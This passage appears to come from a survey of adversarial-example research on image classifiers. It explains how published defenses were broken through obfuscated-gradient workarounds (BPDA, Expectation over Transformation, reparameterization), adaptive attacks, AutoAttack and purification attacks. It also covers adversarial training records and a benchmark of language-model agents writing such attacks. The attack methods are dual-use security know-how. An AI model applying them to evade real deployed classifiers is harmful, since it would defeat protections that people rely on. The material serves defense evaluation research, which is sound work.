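For a value of 0.66 and ten levels, the first digit becomes 0.56, the sixth becomes 0.06, and the last four stay at 0. Rounding these numbers up gives the real row of digits. The paper has them rounded down, which must be a slip, since that would turn all ten into 0. Once x has passed a digit's threshold, the stand-in rises steadily with x, so the backward pass produces a direction to move in. The direction is only roughly right, so the attack often needs more steps. The stand-in has to be kept out of the forward pass, because the attack was many times less effective when Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes.

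Against BPDA, the accuracy of the encoded network fell from 50% to 0%. At about half the budget it was already 1%, no better than an ordinary network. The version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues think this happened because the network was trained only against the weaker attack and could not resist a stronger one.

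An even simpler stand-in works for defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five such methods, including JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. They credited the two strongest methods' success to randomness and to steps that have no gradient. But a cleaned-up picture still looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning as if it did nothing on the backward pass. Using this stand-in, and averaging to deal with the randomness, reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

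### Stochastic gradients

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defense that uses only randomness. It enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, and fills the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. A gradient computed for one pattern may be of little use against the next, and Athalye and colleagues call such gradients stochastic. Combined with an adversarially trained model, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

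Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attack would account for all 12,528 patterns, but they dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried used a small, fixed set of patterns, and the classifier still got 32.8% of the images right. Carlini and Wagner had beaten dropout randomization with a fixed set of random patterns, but against Xie's defense the altered images fitted the chosen patterns too closely and often failed to fool the classifier when it used others.

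The attacker doesn't need to go through every pattern. The aim is to raise the average loss over all of them, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(t(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x), y) ]

Here t is a random resizing and padding, and E is the average over all possible t. At each step the attacker draws a few new values of t, computes the gradient for each, and changes the image in the average direction. A few values give only a rough estimate of the average, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps, and drawing new values each time keeps the image from adapting to one fixed set. This method, called Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. It also made the classifier assign every image to a randomly chosen wrong class, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

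### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both rely on the assumption that adversarial examples differ from normal pictures in ways that a model trained on normal pictures can detect. They replace each incoming image with a similar but more normal one and classify the replacement. *Defense-GAN* (2018), by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. To classify an image x, the defense searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, taking many steps of gradient descent from several starting points. It then classifies G(z).

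To get the gradient of this whole process, an attacker has to work back through every step of the search, as if the steps were layers in one very deep network. This multiplies the steps' rates of change together. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the gradient either vanishes or explodes. Samangouei and colleagues attacked their defense through the full search, with no limit on the size of the change, and fooled their strongest version less than 5% of the time.

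Reparameterization avoids the search by having the attacker adjust z, rather than the pixels of x, until G(z) looks close to the original picture but the classifier mislabels it. A perfect search would return G(z) unchanged because the generator can produce it exactly, so the attacker can skip the search and compute the gradient through the generator just once. The attack succeeded on every image, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed against an unprotected network.

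But those examples failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and shifted the attacker's pictures slightly. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%. Part of the defense's remaining strength therefore came from its imperfect search. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, so reparameterization did not break any of the seven defenses as their inventors had built them.

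### Five signs of a faulty test

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect the attack before trusting the defense:

- One-step attacks do better than repeated ones. A repeated attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker who knows the model can do everything that an outsider can. In the thermometer paper, examples built on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%.
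- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fall to 0%. Defense-GAN's strongest version stayed above 95%.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A random change is far less effective than one that follows a useful gradient. If trying 100,000 random points within the budget turns up an example, the gradient is misleading the attack.
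- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attacker has only gained options. A rate that stays level well short of 100% means the attack isn't using them.

They warn that the list may not identify every case, but it does identify Ma and colleagues' detector from the table. The detector uses the outputs of the network's layers to measure how an image's distances to its nearest neighbors are spread out, because these distances look different for adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector with an attack that could change the image without limit, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explained that the gradient shows how to move relative to an image's current neighbors, but the neighbors change as the image does, so the direction stops being right. They instead ignored the detector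 and built examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Xie and colleagues' results show something close to the first sign. When the attacker didn't know about the random resizing, a one-step attack reduced one network's accuracy to 52.4%, while the much stronger Carlini–Wagner attack left it at 96.9%. They concluded that multi-step attacks fit one network too closely to carry over to a resized picture. Another likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its pictures end up barely across the network's decision boundary, and a slight resizing can push them back.

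The defense papers were half evaluation, yet their results were badly wrong. In a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues blamed habits from ordinary machine learning, where running a model once on a fixed test set gives a fair measure of its accuracy. No fixed set of images can test security, because an attacker will design new ones for that particular defense. The researchers wanted designers to make a real attempt to prove their own defense wrong, and to publish if the attempt failed.

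Their paper also argues against ruling out attacks because they take too long. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust. The paper also recommends combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the model is 50% accurate against each attack separately, but an attacker with both can fool it on every image.

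### The two defenses that held

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks worked on many images but did not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They had already run all the checks on the list themselves.

Na and colleagues' claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, though it was a much smaller claim. The method builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them to help train a second. Na and colleagues tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and claimed only 16% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues later measured 15% at a budget of 0.015, about half the usual limit. The defense was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

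### How the defense authors replied

Bo Li, a co-author of the nearest-neighbor detector, told WIRED that the attack had shown "some problems we need to take into account". Zachary Lipton, a co-author of stochastic activation pruning, said he hadn't looked at the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defense. Google and Yang Song, a co-author of PixelDefend, declined to comment on the analysis of their papers.

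Other researchers had raised points with Athalye and colleagues directly. Guo and colleagues suggested that their defense might do better against an attacker who lacks full details of the quilting. Ma and colleagues said they had never intended their detector as a defense. That is a fair objection to including it among the seven, although their paper did argue that the detector was hard to evade.

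The most serious correction, in 2020, concerned stochastic activation pruning, a defense that Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018). It switches off random neurons in a trained network and scales up the rest. In a layer of m neurons, it makes m random draws that favor the most active neurons, and keeps every neuron drawn at least once. It runs each image through the network many times and averages the outputs.

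Carlini had rebuilt the defense for the 2018 study but left out the averaging. A single run is less accurate, so he had to double the number of draws to match the original's clean accuracy of about 83%. Doubling the draws raises an average neuron's chance of staying on from roughly 63% to 86%, so he had attacked a version with much less randomness.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, ran the old attack on a correct version of the defense. It turned fewer than half of the images into the chosen wrong class, even with more than 10,000 steps. They then checked for the warning signs and found one: examples built on the same network without the defense succeeded 70% of the time, more often than the white-box attack. They therefore used BPDA, with the random pruning on the forward pass and the plain network on the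 backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The defense did turn out to be broken, but the 2018 attack had not shown this. In a 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini had said that errors are okay when evaluating a defense but not when evaluating an attack. According to the erratum, he was solely responsible for this error, and the need for a different setting should have alerted him to it. The error was discovered only because both teams had published their code.

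## Thirteen defenses tested in 2020, and defenses broken since

In 2017, almost no papers proposing a defense tested it with an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for that particular defense. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this better testing had led to defenses that worked. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke or weakened every one.

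The researchers chose each of the thirteen defenses to illustrate a different idea, so the sample was not random. But they chose them before attacking any and reported on all of them, so they did not select the failures. The inventors of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted only three papers without a real attempt at an adaptive attack. He had expected clear progress, and was most worried that the defenses failed in the same ways as earlier ones, though the inventors had argued at length that they would not.

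These are the results for six of the thirteen on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
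| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept much of their accuracy, but all three include some form of adversarial training, which offers protection by itself. Mixup inference, for example, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. The underlying network was 42.5% accurate under attack without blending, so the blending added almost no protection.

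### k-winners-take-all

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers. An ordinary network usually sets the negative ones to zero and passes the rest to the next layer. Xiao and colleagues kept only the k largest numbers in each layer and set the others to zero. In their strongest version, k was a tenth of the list's length.

Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.20, and k is 2. The layer passes on 0.90 and 0.51 and sets the other two to 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle values, the second output drops from 0.51 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 0.51, so the next layer receives a very different list. Real layers have far more numbers and many near-ties, so these jumps happen constantly. The gradient still exists between jumps, but it is only informative within a tiny region around the image, up to the next jump.

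Xiao and colleagues deliberately based their whole defense on obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had treated as a flaw. That is why Tramèr and colleagues wanted to test it. Xiao and colleagues claimed 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with the new rule and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them from new starting points. They also built adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. But two networks trained from different random starting weights can end up very different inside, and even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues did not try black-box attacks that repeatedly query the defended network itself.

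Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then moved an image slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gap stayed level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within a change of 0.1%.

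The loss was like a staircase, flat at any one point but sloped over longer distances, so the final attack estimated its average slope over a whole neighborhood. At each step, it did this by making 20,000 random changes to the image, each about as large as the budget. With 100 steps, this takes about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for the network with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% for the other.

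With adversarial training alone, a network of the same design has over 40% accuracy under attack, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of that protection. The network had trained only against a weakened attack, the same problem as with thermometer encoding but more severe.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where a sender can add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can still read it when noise flips a few of them. Their defense gives each class its own string of 0s and 1s and trains a separate network to predict each bit. If "cat" is 011010 and the networks output 011110, the nearest valid string is still "cat", so an attacker has to flip several bits at once. Because each network learns to divide the classes into 0s and 1s differently, they hoped that an image that fooled one network would not fool the others.

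Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but they also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, a sign that their test was faulty. Color values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat gray. A classifier can't tell identical images apart, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Verma and Swami took the steep drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but the drop should have been much larger.

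Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network's score passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Rounding loses information along the way. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about 0.999999998, which the usual 32-bit format stores as exactly 1. The calculated rate of change is then 0, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

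The repair was to remove the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack and use the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. Three standard refinements then brought it under 5%:

- The attack tried each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
- It made five attempts per class, each from a different random starting point.
- It kept an adversarial example found at any step, even if later steps lost it again.

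### Why one attack was not enough

Tramèr and colleagues broke k-winners-take-all by estimating slopes from random changes, and the error-correcting codes by removing unstable steps. Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for differing in how they rank the wrong classes. Its gradients were usable, and the main problem was that its inventors had stopped most of their attacks after ten steps. Making each step three times larger cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

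*The Odds are Odd* proposed adding random noise to an image and flagging it as adversarial if the classifier's scores shift too much. The paper reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. The two standard attacks fail against this defense for opposite reasons. PGD pushes the wrong class far ahead, so the classifier is unusually confident and noise lowers that confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched that picture's. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught only 10% or 17% of them, depending on the version. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none.

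Asymmetrical adversarial training was the hardest defense to find a flaw in. It trains one detector per class, and in one version the class with the highest detector score wins. Its inventors had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold. But the attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which it can do by raising every detector's score equally, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues call such a goal inconsistent, because even achieving it perfectly may not produce a wrong answer. Their own attack picked one wrong class and raised its score relative to the highest of the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

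All these attacks used known techniques, and most were simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried. The hard part was working out which technique to use against each defense. Designers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without fitting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues give an informal rule that explains why this cannot work in general. For any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automatic tool can fully test a defense.

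### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that people testing defenses often chose poor settings for PGD, especially the step size, or relied on several nearly identical attacks. Their automatic tool, AutoAttack, can catch these common mistakes. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

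The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can search widely. At set points, it checks whether at least three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss and whether the best result is still improving. If either check fails, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The only setting is the total number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

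The second attack moves in the same way but replaces the cross-entropy loss, which was behind many of the vanishing gradients in earlier defenses. The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. For the earlier picture of class A, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or −0.75. Defensive distillation turned these scores into 400, 100 and 0, and the loss is still −0.75, so multiplying all the scores by the same number no longer hides anything. The Carlini–Wagner loss does change, because it uses the gap between the top two scores, which grows from 3 to 300. AutoAttack uses a slightly altered formula to target nine wrong classes in turn.

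The attack's loss function made a large difference on one of the tested CIFAR-10 networks, which was 81.3% accurate on clean images. The first attack, which uses cross-entropy, reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while the second reduced it to 41.2%. The network's inventors had reported 43.2% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently used a better attack than plain cross-entropy.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, instead of using the whole budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it is useful when a defense has made them unreliable. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, checks the scores after each one, and keeps the changes that help.

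Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness, and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models or settings, averaging the gradient over 20 runs. All nine had lower accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

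The new tests also changed the ranking. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two highest claims were 68.7%, by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, by Wang and Zhang. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.5% and 26.9%, both below the result for Mądry and colleagues' older network, which fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. A network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra data, ranked first, falling only from 62.5% to 59.5%.

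Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should not be the only one. The k-winners-take-all defense kept 18.5% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 0.16% against the attack designed for that defense. Tramèr and colleagues add that AutoAttack cannot be used directly on detectors, which reject images as well as classifying them. AutoAttack still became the standard measure, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, with AutoAttack results for more than 120 models.

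### Cleaning images with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to replace an attacked image with a more normal one before classifying it. This approach is called purification, and it became popular again when better image generators arrived. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, a network that creates images by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. Their defense, DiffPure, starts from the attacked image x_a and first adds noise:

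x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is random noise (not the perturbation budget), t* sets how long the noising lasts, and α sets how much of the image remains. With α at 0.9, the defense multiplies the image by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. The noise is then several times stronger than the attacker's change and should mask it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, leaving a clean-looking picture for an ordinary classifier.

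The choice of t* is a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that as noise builds up, attacked images as a group become statistically more like clean ones. But too much noise also erases the object, so the model may restore a cat as a dog. They also derived a limit on how far the restored picture can be from the clean original, which grows with t*. This limit is too loose to guarantee a correct label. For a CIFAR-10 image with α at 0.9, the noise term alone allows a distance of at least 26 in the ℓ2 norm, many times larger than any change the attacker may make.

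DiffPure works with an existing classifier without retraining it. It also doesn't require knowing the type of attack in advance, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the attacks used in training. Nie and colleagues reported that under AutoAttack, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Against types of attack the trained networks had not seen, the advantage reached 36 points.

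Testing such a defense is difficult because an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step. The usual method stores the result of each step, so longer purification needs more memory. Researchers who proposed earlier purification methods had avoided this problem by testing them with approximate gradients or only black-box attacks. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process instead of storing every step. Memory use then stays constant as the number of steps grows, but the gradient is accurate only if numerical errors in solving the equation are small.

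This was a more serious test than most, but its attacks were not designed for diffusion models. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients had also protected Defense-GAN. The paper presents an attack that addresses all three problems and reports that it succeeded against diffusion-based purification. DiffPure's lead over adversarial training was only a few points in the standard test, so a moderate loss of accuracy would erase it.

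Later designers tried to guide the denoising to keep the restored picture closer to the original. One method, MimicDiffusion, tries to make the model follow the path it would have taken from a clean image. According to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), researchers had focused on guidance before anyone had done a basic evaluation of the guided methods.

### Sabre and Ensemble Everything Everywhere

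In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras on a defense called Sabre. Sabre filters an image to remove adversarial noise and then reconstructs it. Carlini (2024) reports breaking Sabre in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

Two of the published results made Carlini suspicious. The inventors claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, although an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same gray, which limits any classifier to 10%. They also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), and explained that the defense removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini replied that an "attack" that returned the original image unchanged would then be stronger than the ones they had used.

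The evaluation code used BPDA to approximate the filter's gradient, although the filter didn't need an approximation. Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the filter's actual gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The inventors replied that they had released incomplete code, and published a new version. It contained an extra step, not described in their paper, that rounds the pixel values. Rounding has no useful gradient, for the same reason as thermometer encoding, so this time the attack needed BPDA, which the new code left out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

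The inventors then said the defense needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini says he asked for details six times in six weeks and also approached the conference's program chairs, without result. He published his account in early May. Later that month the inventors sent new code, with about 300 lines changed, and he broke that version by disabling one line.

Carlini objected to repairs that changed the defense, not to bugs in research code. The published defense was insecure without the rounding step, so if that step was essential, the paper should have described it. Athalye and colleagues had already set a rule in 2018 that when designers modify a defense after a test, the next adaptive attack must take account of the modified version. Each of Sabre's repairs therefore needed a new evaluation, which Carlini carried out.

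The conference had made such a mistake before Sabre. Carlini points to a paper it accepted in 2023, which claimed that attackers with a budget of 2.5 would succeed only about 30% of the time, even though a budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a more unusual design that feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the answers from several of the network's layers. A team that included Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated it later that year and found that the randomness and the way of combining answers masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive attacks removed most of the claimed robustness. Randomness and combined networks had caused the same problem in some of the thirteen defenses of 2020.

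### Can language models do the testing?

By May 2024, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and wondered why so few other people were doing it. A language model that could read a defense's code and write an attack for it would remove much of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language models can do this.

They began with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted to the arXiv preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defenses. They then checked these by hand for public code and sufficiently different ideas, which left 211 papers. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They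 were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers.

They also included 24 defenses from a Google course that teaches people to evaluate robustness. The course uses real defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. For each defense, a language-model agent (a model that can run programs and edit files) receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return 1,000 altered images. In the March 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues counted a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

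General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the classifier to run on an image, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries the fast gradient sign method, and then runs an iterative attack. In the paper's final version, published in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, one of the newest models tested, broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the teaching defenses, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real ones. Results on the teaching defenses were therefore a poor guide to which model would be more useful in practice.

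In the March results, the best agent on real code at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 20 of the 51 defenses before it could begin an attack, because it couldn't get them to run in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22 of the other 31. The fast gradient sign method worked for 13 of these, and the repeated attack worked for 11. In real research code, the important step is often buried among a thousand irrelevant lines, or the image processing is complicated and hard to rewrite. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, an older machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

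Besides messy code, the agent struggled with defenses that obfuscated their gradients. It sometimes computed a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case it wrote its own replacement, which returned the sum of the pixel values. Following the resulting gradient brought it no closer to an adversarial example, and it never worked out how to fix the problem. Tramèr and colleagues thought people would always have to do this part of the job by hand.

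Carlini and colleagues warn that the agents' successes are not conclusive evidence against the defenses, because they sometimes had to simplify a defense or guess its settings. Some of the models may also have seen published attacks on these defenses during training, but this probably didn't help much, since giving a model the attack paper barely raised its success rate. The tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in the March version. All these figures come from models available by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

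## Adversarial training, the defense that survived attack

In these evaluations, adversarial training was often the only part of a defense that still worked. The method attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013, but their attack was too slow for regular use in training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples against the network's latest weights throughout training.

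Networks trained this way resist one-step attacks much better than ordinary networks, but multi-step attacks still fool them, because the training only rewards the network for being right at the point where the step ends. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway along the step, and falls back to 0.2 at the end. At a loss of 3, the network gives the correct class a probability of only 5%. The one-step attack jumps over this peak and ends at an image the network still classifies correctly, while an attack that takes ten small steps stops near the peak and succeeds. This is gradient masking again, but here the network learns it in training instead of having it designed in.

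Starting the single step from a random point within the budget helps prevent this. Eric Wong and colleagues used this method in 2020, and their CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 43.2% on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of AutoAttack results.

### Training against the worst case

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD) and wrote the goal of training as a formula. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give it in this form for the usual budget:

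min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and f_θ for the network. The inner part takes an image x with correct label y and searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. E averages these worst-case losses over all images, and training adjusts the weights to make this average as small as possible.

If the worst loss for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half for every permitted version of that image, so no attack within the budget can succeed. But training can't find the exact maximum. It uses the highest loss that PGD reaches, and a stronger attack may reach a higher one, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to resist every attack within the budget.

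Adversarial training adds nothing to the network that would hide its gradients. A network could still learn to make the training attack fail without becoming robust, but the attack takes ten steps from a random start, so the network would have to distort its loss over much of the permitted region. That is probably harder than becoming somewhat robust. Years of stronger attacks have hardly reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, which supports this view.

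### One training step and its cost

Bartoldson and colleagues use settings that are common in recent work. Each step takes a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and does the following:

1. It adds a random change of up to 8/255 to every color value.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD, each of which moves every color value by 2/255.
3. It runs the altered images and the originals through the network and computes the training loss.
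4. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them.

Ten steps can move a color value by 20/255, while the permitted range is only 16/255 wide, so the attack can cross the whole range from any starting point.

The loss in the third step is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. The attack is designed to maximize that difference. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

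Bartoldson and colleagues measure the compute for adversarial training in units of one forward pass of an image through the network. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass. An attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, but takes only about 2 units because its backward pass skips the gradients for the weights. Ten attack steps therefore take 20 units, and computing the outputs for the original image adds 1. The training loss needs two more forward passes and a backward pass of double size, which add 6. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of an ordinary step.

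### The record on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts a defense only if it generally has nonzero gradients, uses no randomness and runs no optimization while classifying. These rules exclude most designs that had misled earlier testers. *RobustBench* also welcomes results from adaptive attacks, to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured.

An ordinary network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The record for robust accuracy has passed from Mądry and colleagues to teams led by Yair Carmon, Sven Gowal, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, ShengYun Peng and Brian Bartoldson. The table shows the best network at the end of each year, leaving out a disputed claim from 2024.

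| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Team | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Mądry | Training on PGD attacks |
| 2018 | No change | | | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Carmon | Extra images without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Gowal | Extra images and a much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Rebuffi | Extra images, also cut up and recombined |
| 2022 | No change | | | |
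| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Peng | Synthetic images and a modified network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | Bartoldson | More synthetic images and a larger network |

Much of the gain came from data. In 2020, Gowal's team found that training a large network with extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%, or about nine percentage points. A smaller network trained with the extra images reached 62.8%, so using the larger network added about three points.

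Synthetic images then turned out to work as well as real ones. In 2021, Gowal's team used 100 million images from a diffusion model in place of the extra real images, and a network of the same size reached 66.1%. Two years later, Zekai Wang's team used a better diffusion model and raised this to 70.7%. Peng's team added only 0.4 points to that by changing the network's design.

A measurement in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why data matter so much. Under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, Peng's network correctly classified 93.4% of its training images but only 73.9% of the test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.2% and 93.3%. Much of the network's resistance to attacks on its training images did not carry over to new ones.

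The leaderboard's most recent model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Researchers may have published better results elsewhere without submitting them, so this doesn't prove that progress has stopped.

### The disputed 75%

Amini and colleagues claim a higher record of 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Their method, MeanSparse, modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network without retraining it. Each layer of a network produces many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different patterns. For each channel, MeanSparse calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the values over the training images. It then replaces every value close to the average with the average. For example, if the average is 2.0, the standard deviation is 1.0 and the cutoff is 0.2 standard deviations, then 1.9 and 2.1 both become 2.0, while 2.5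 stays the same.

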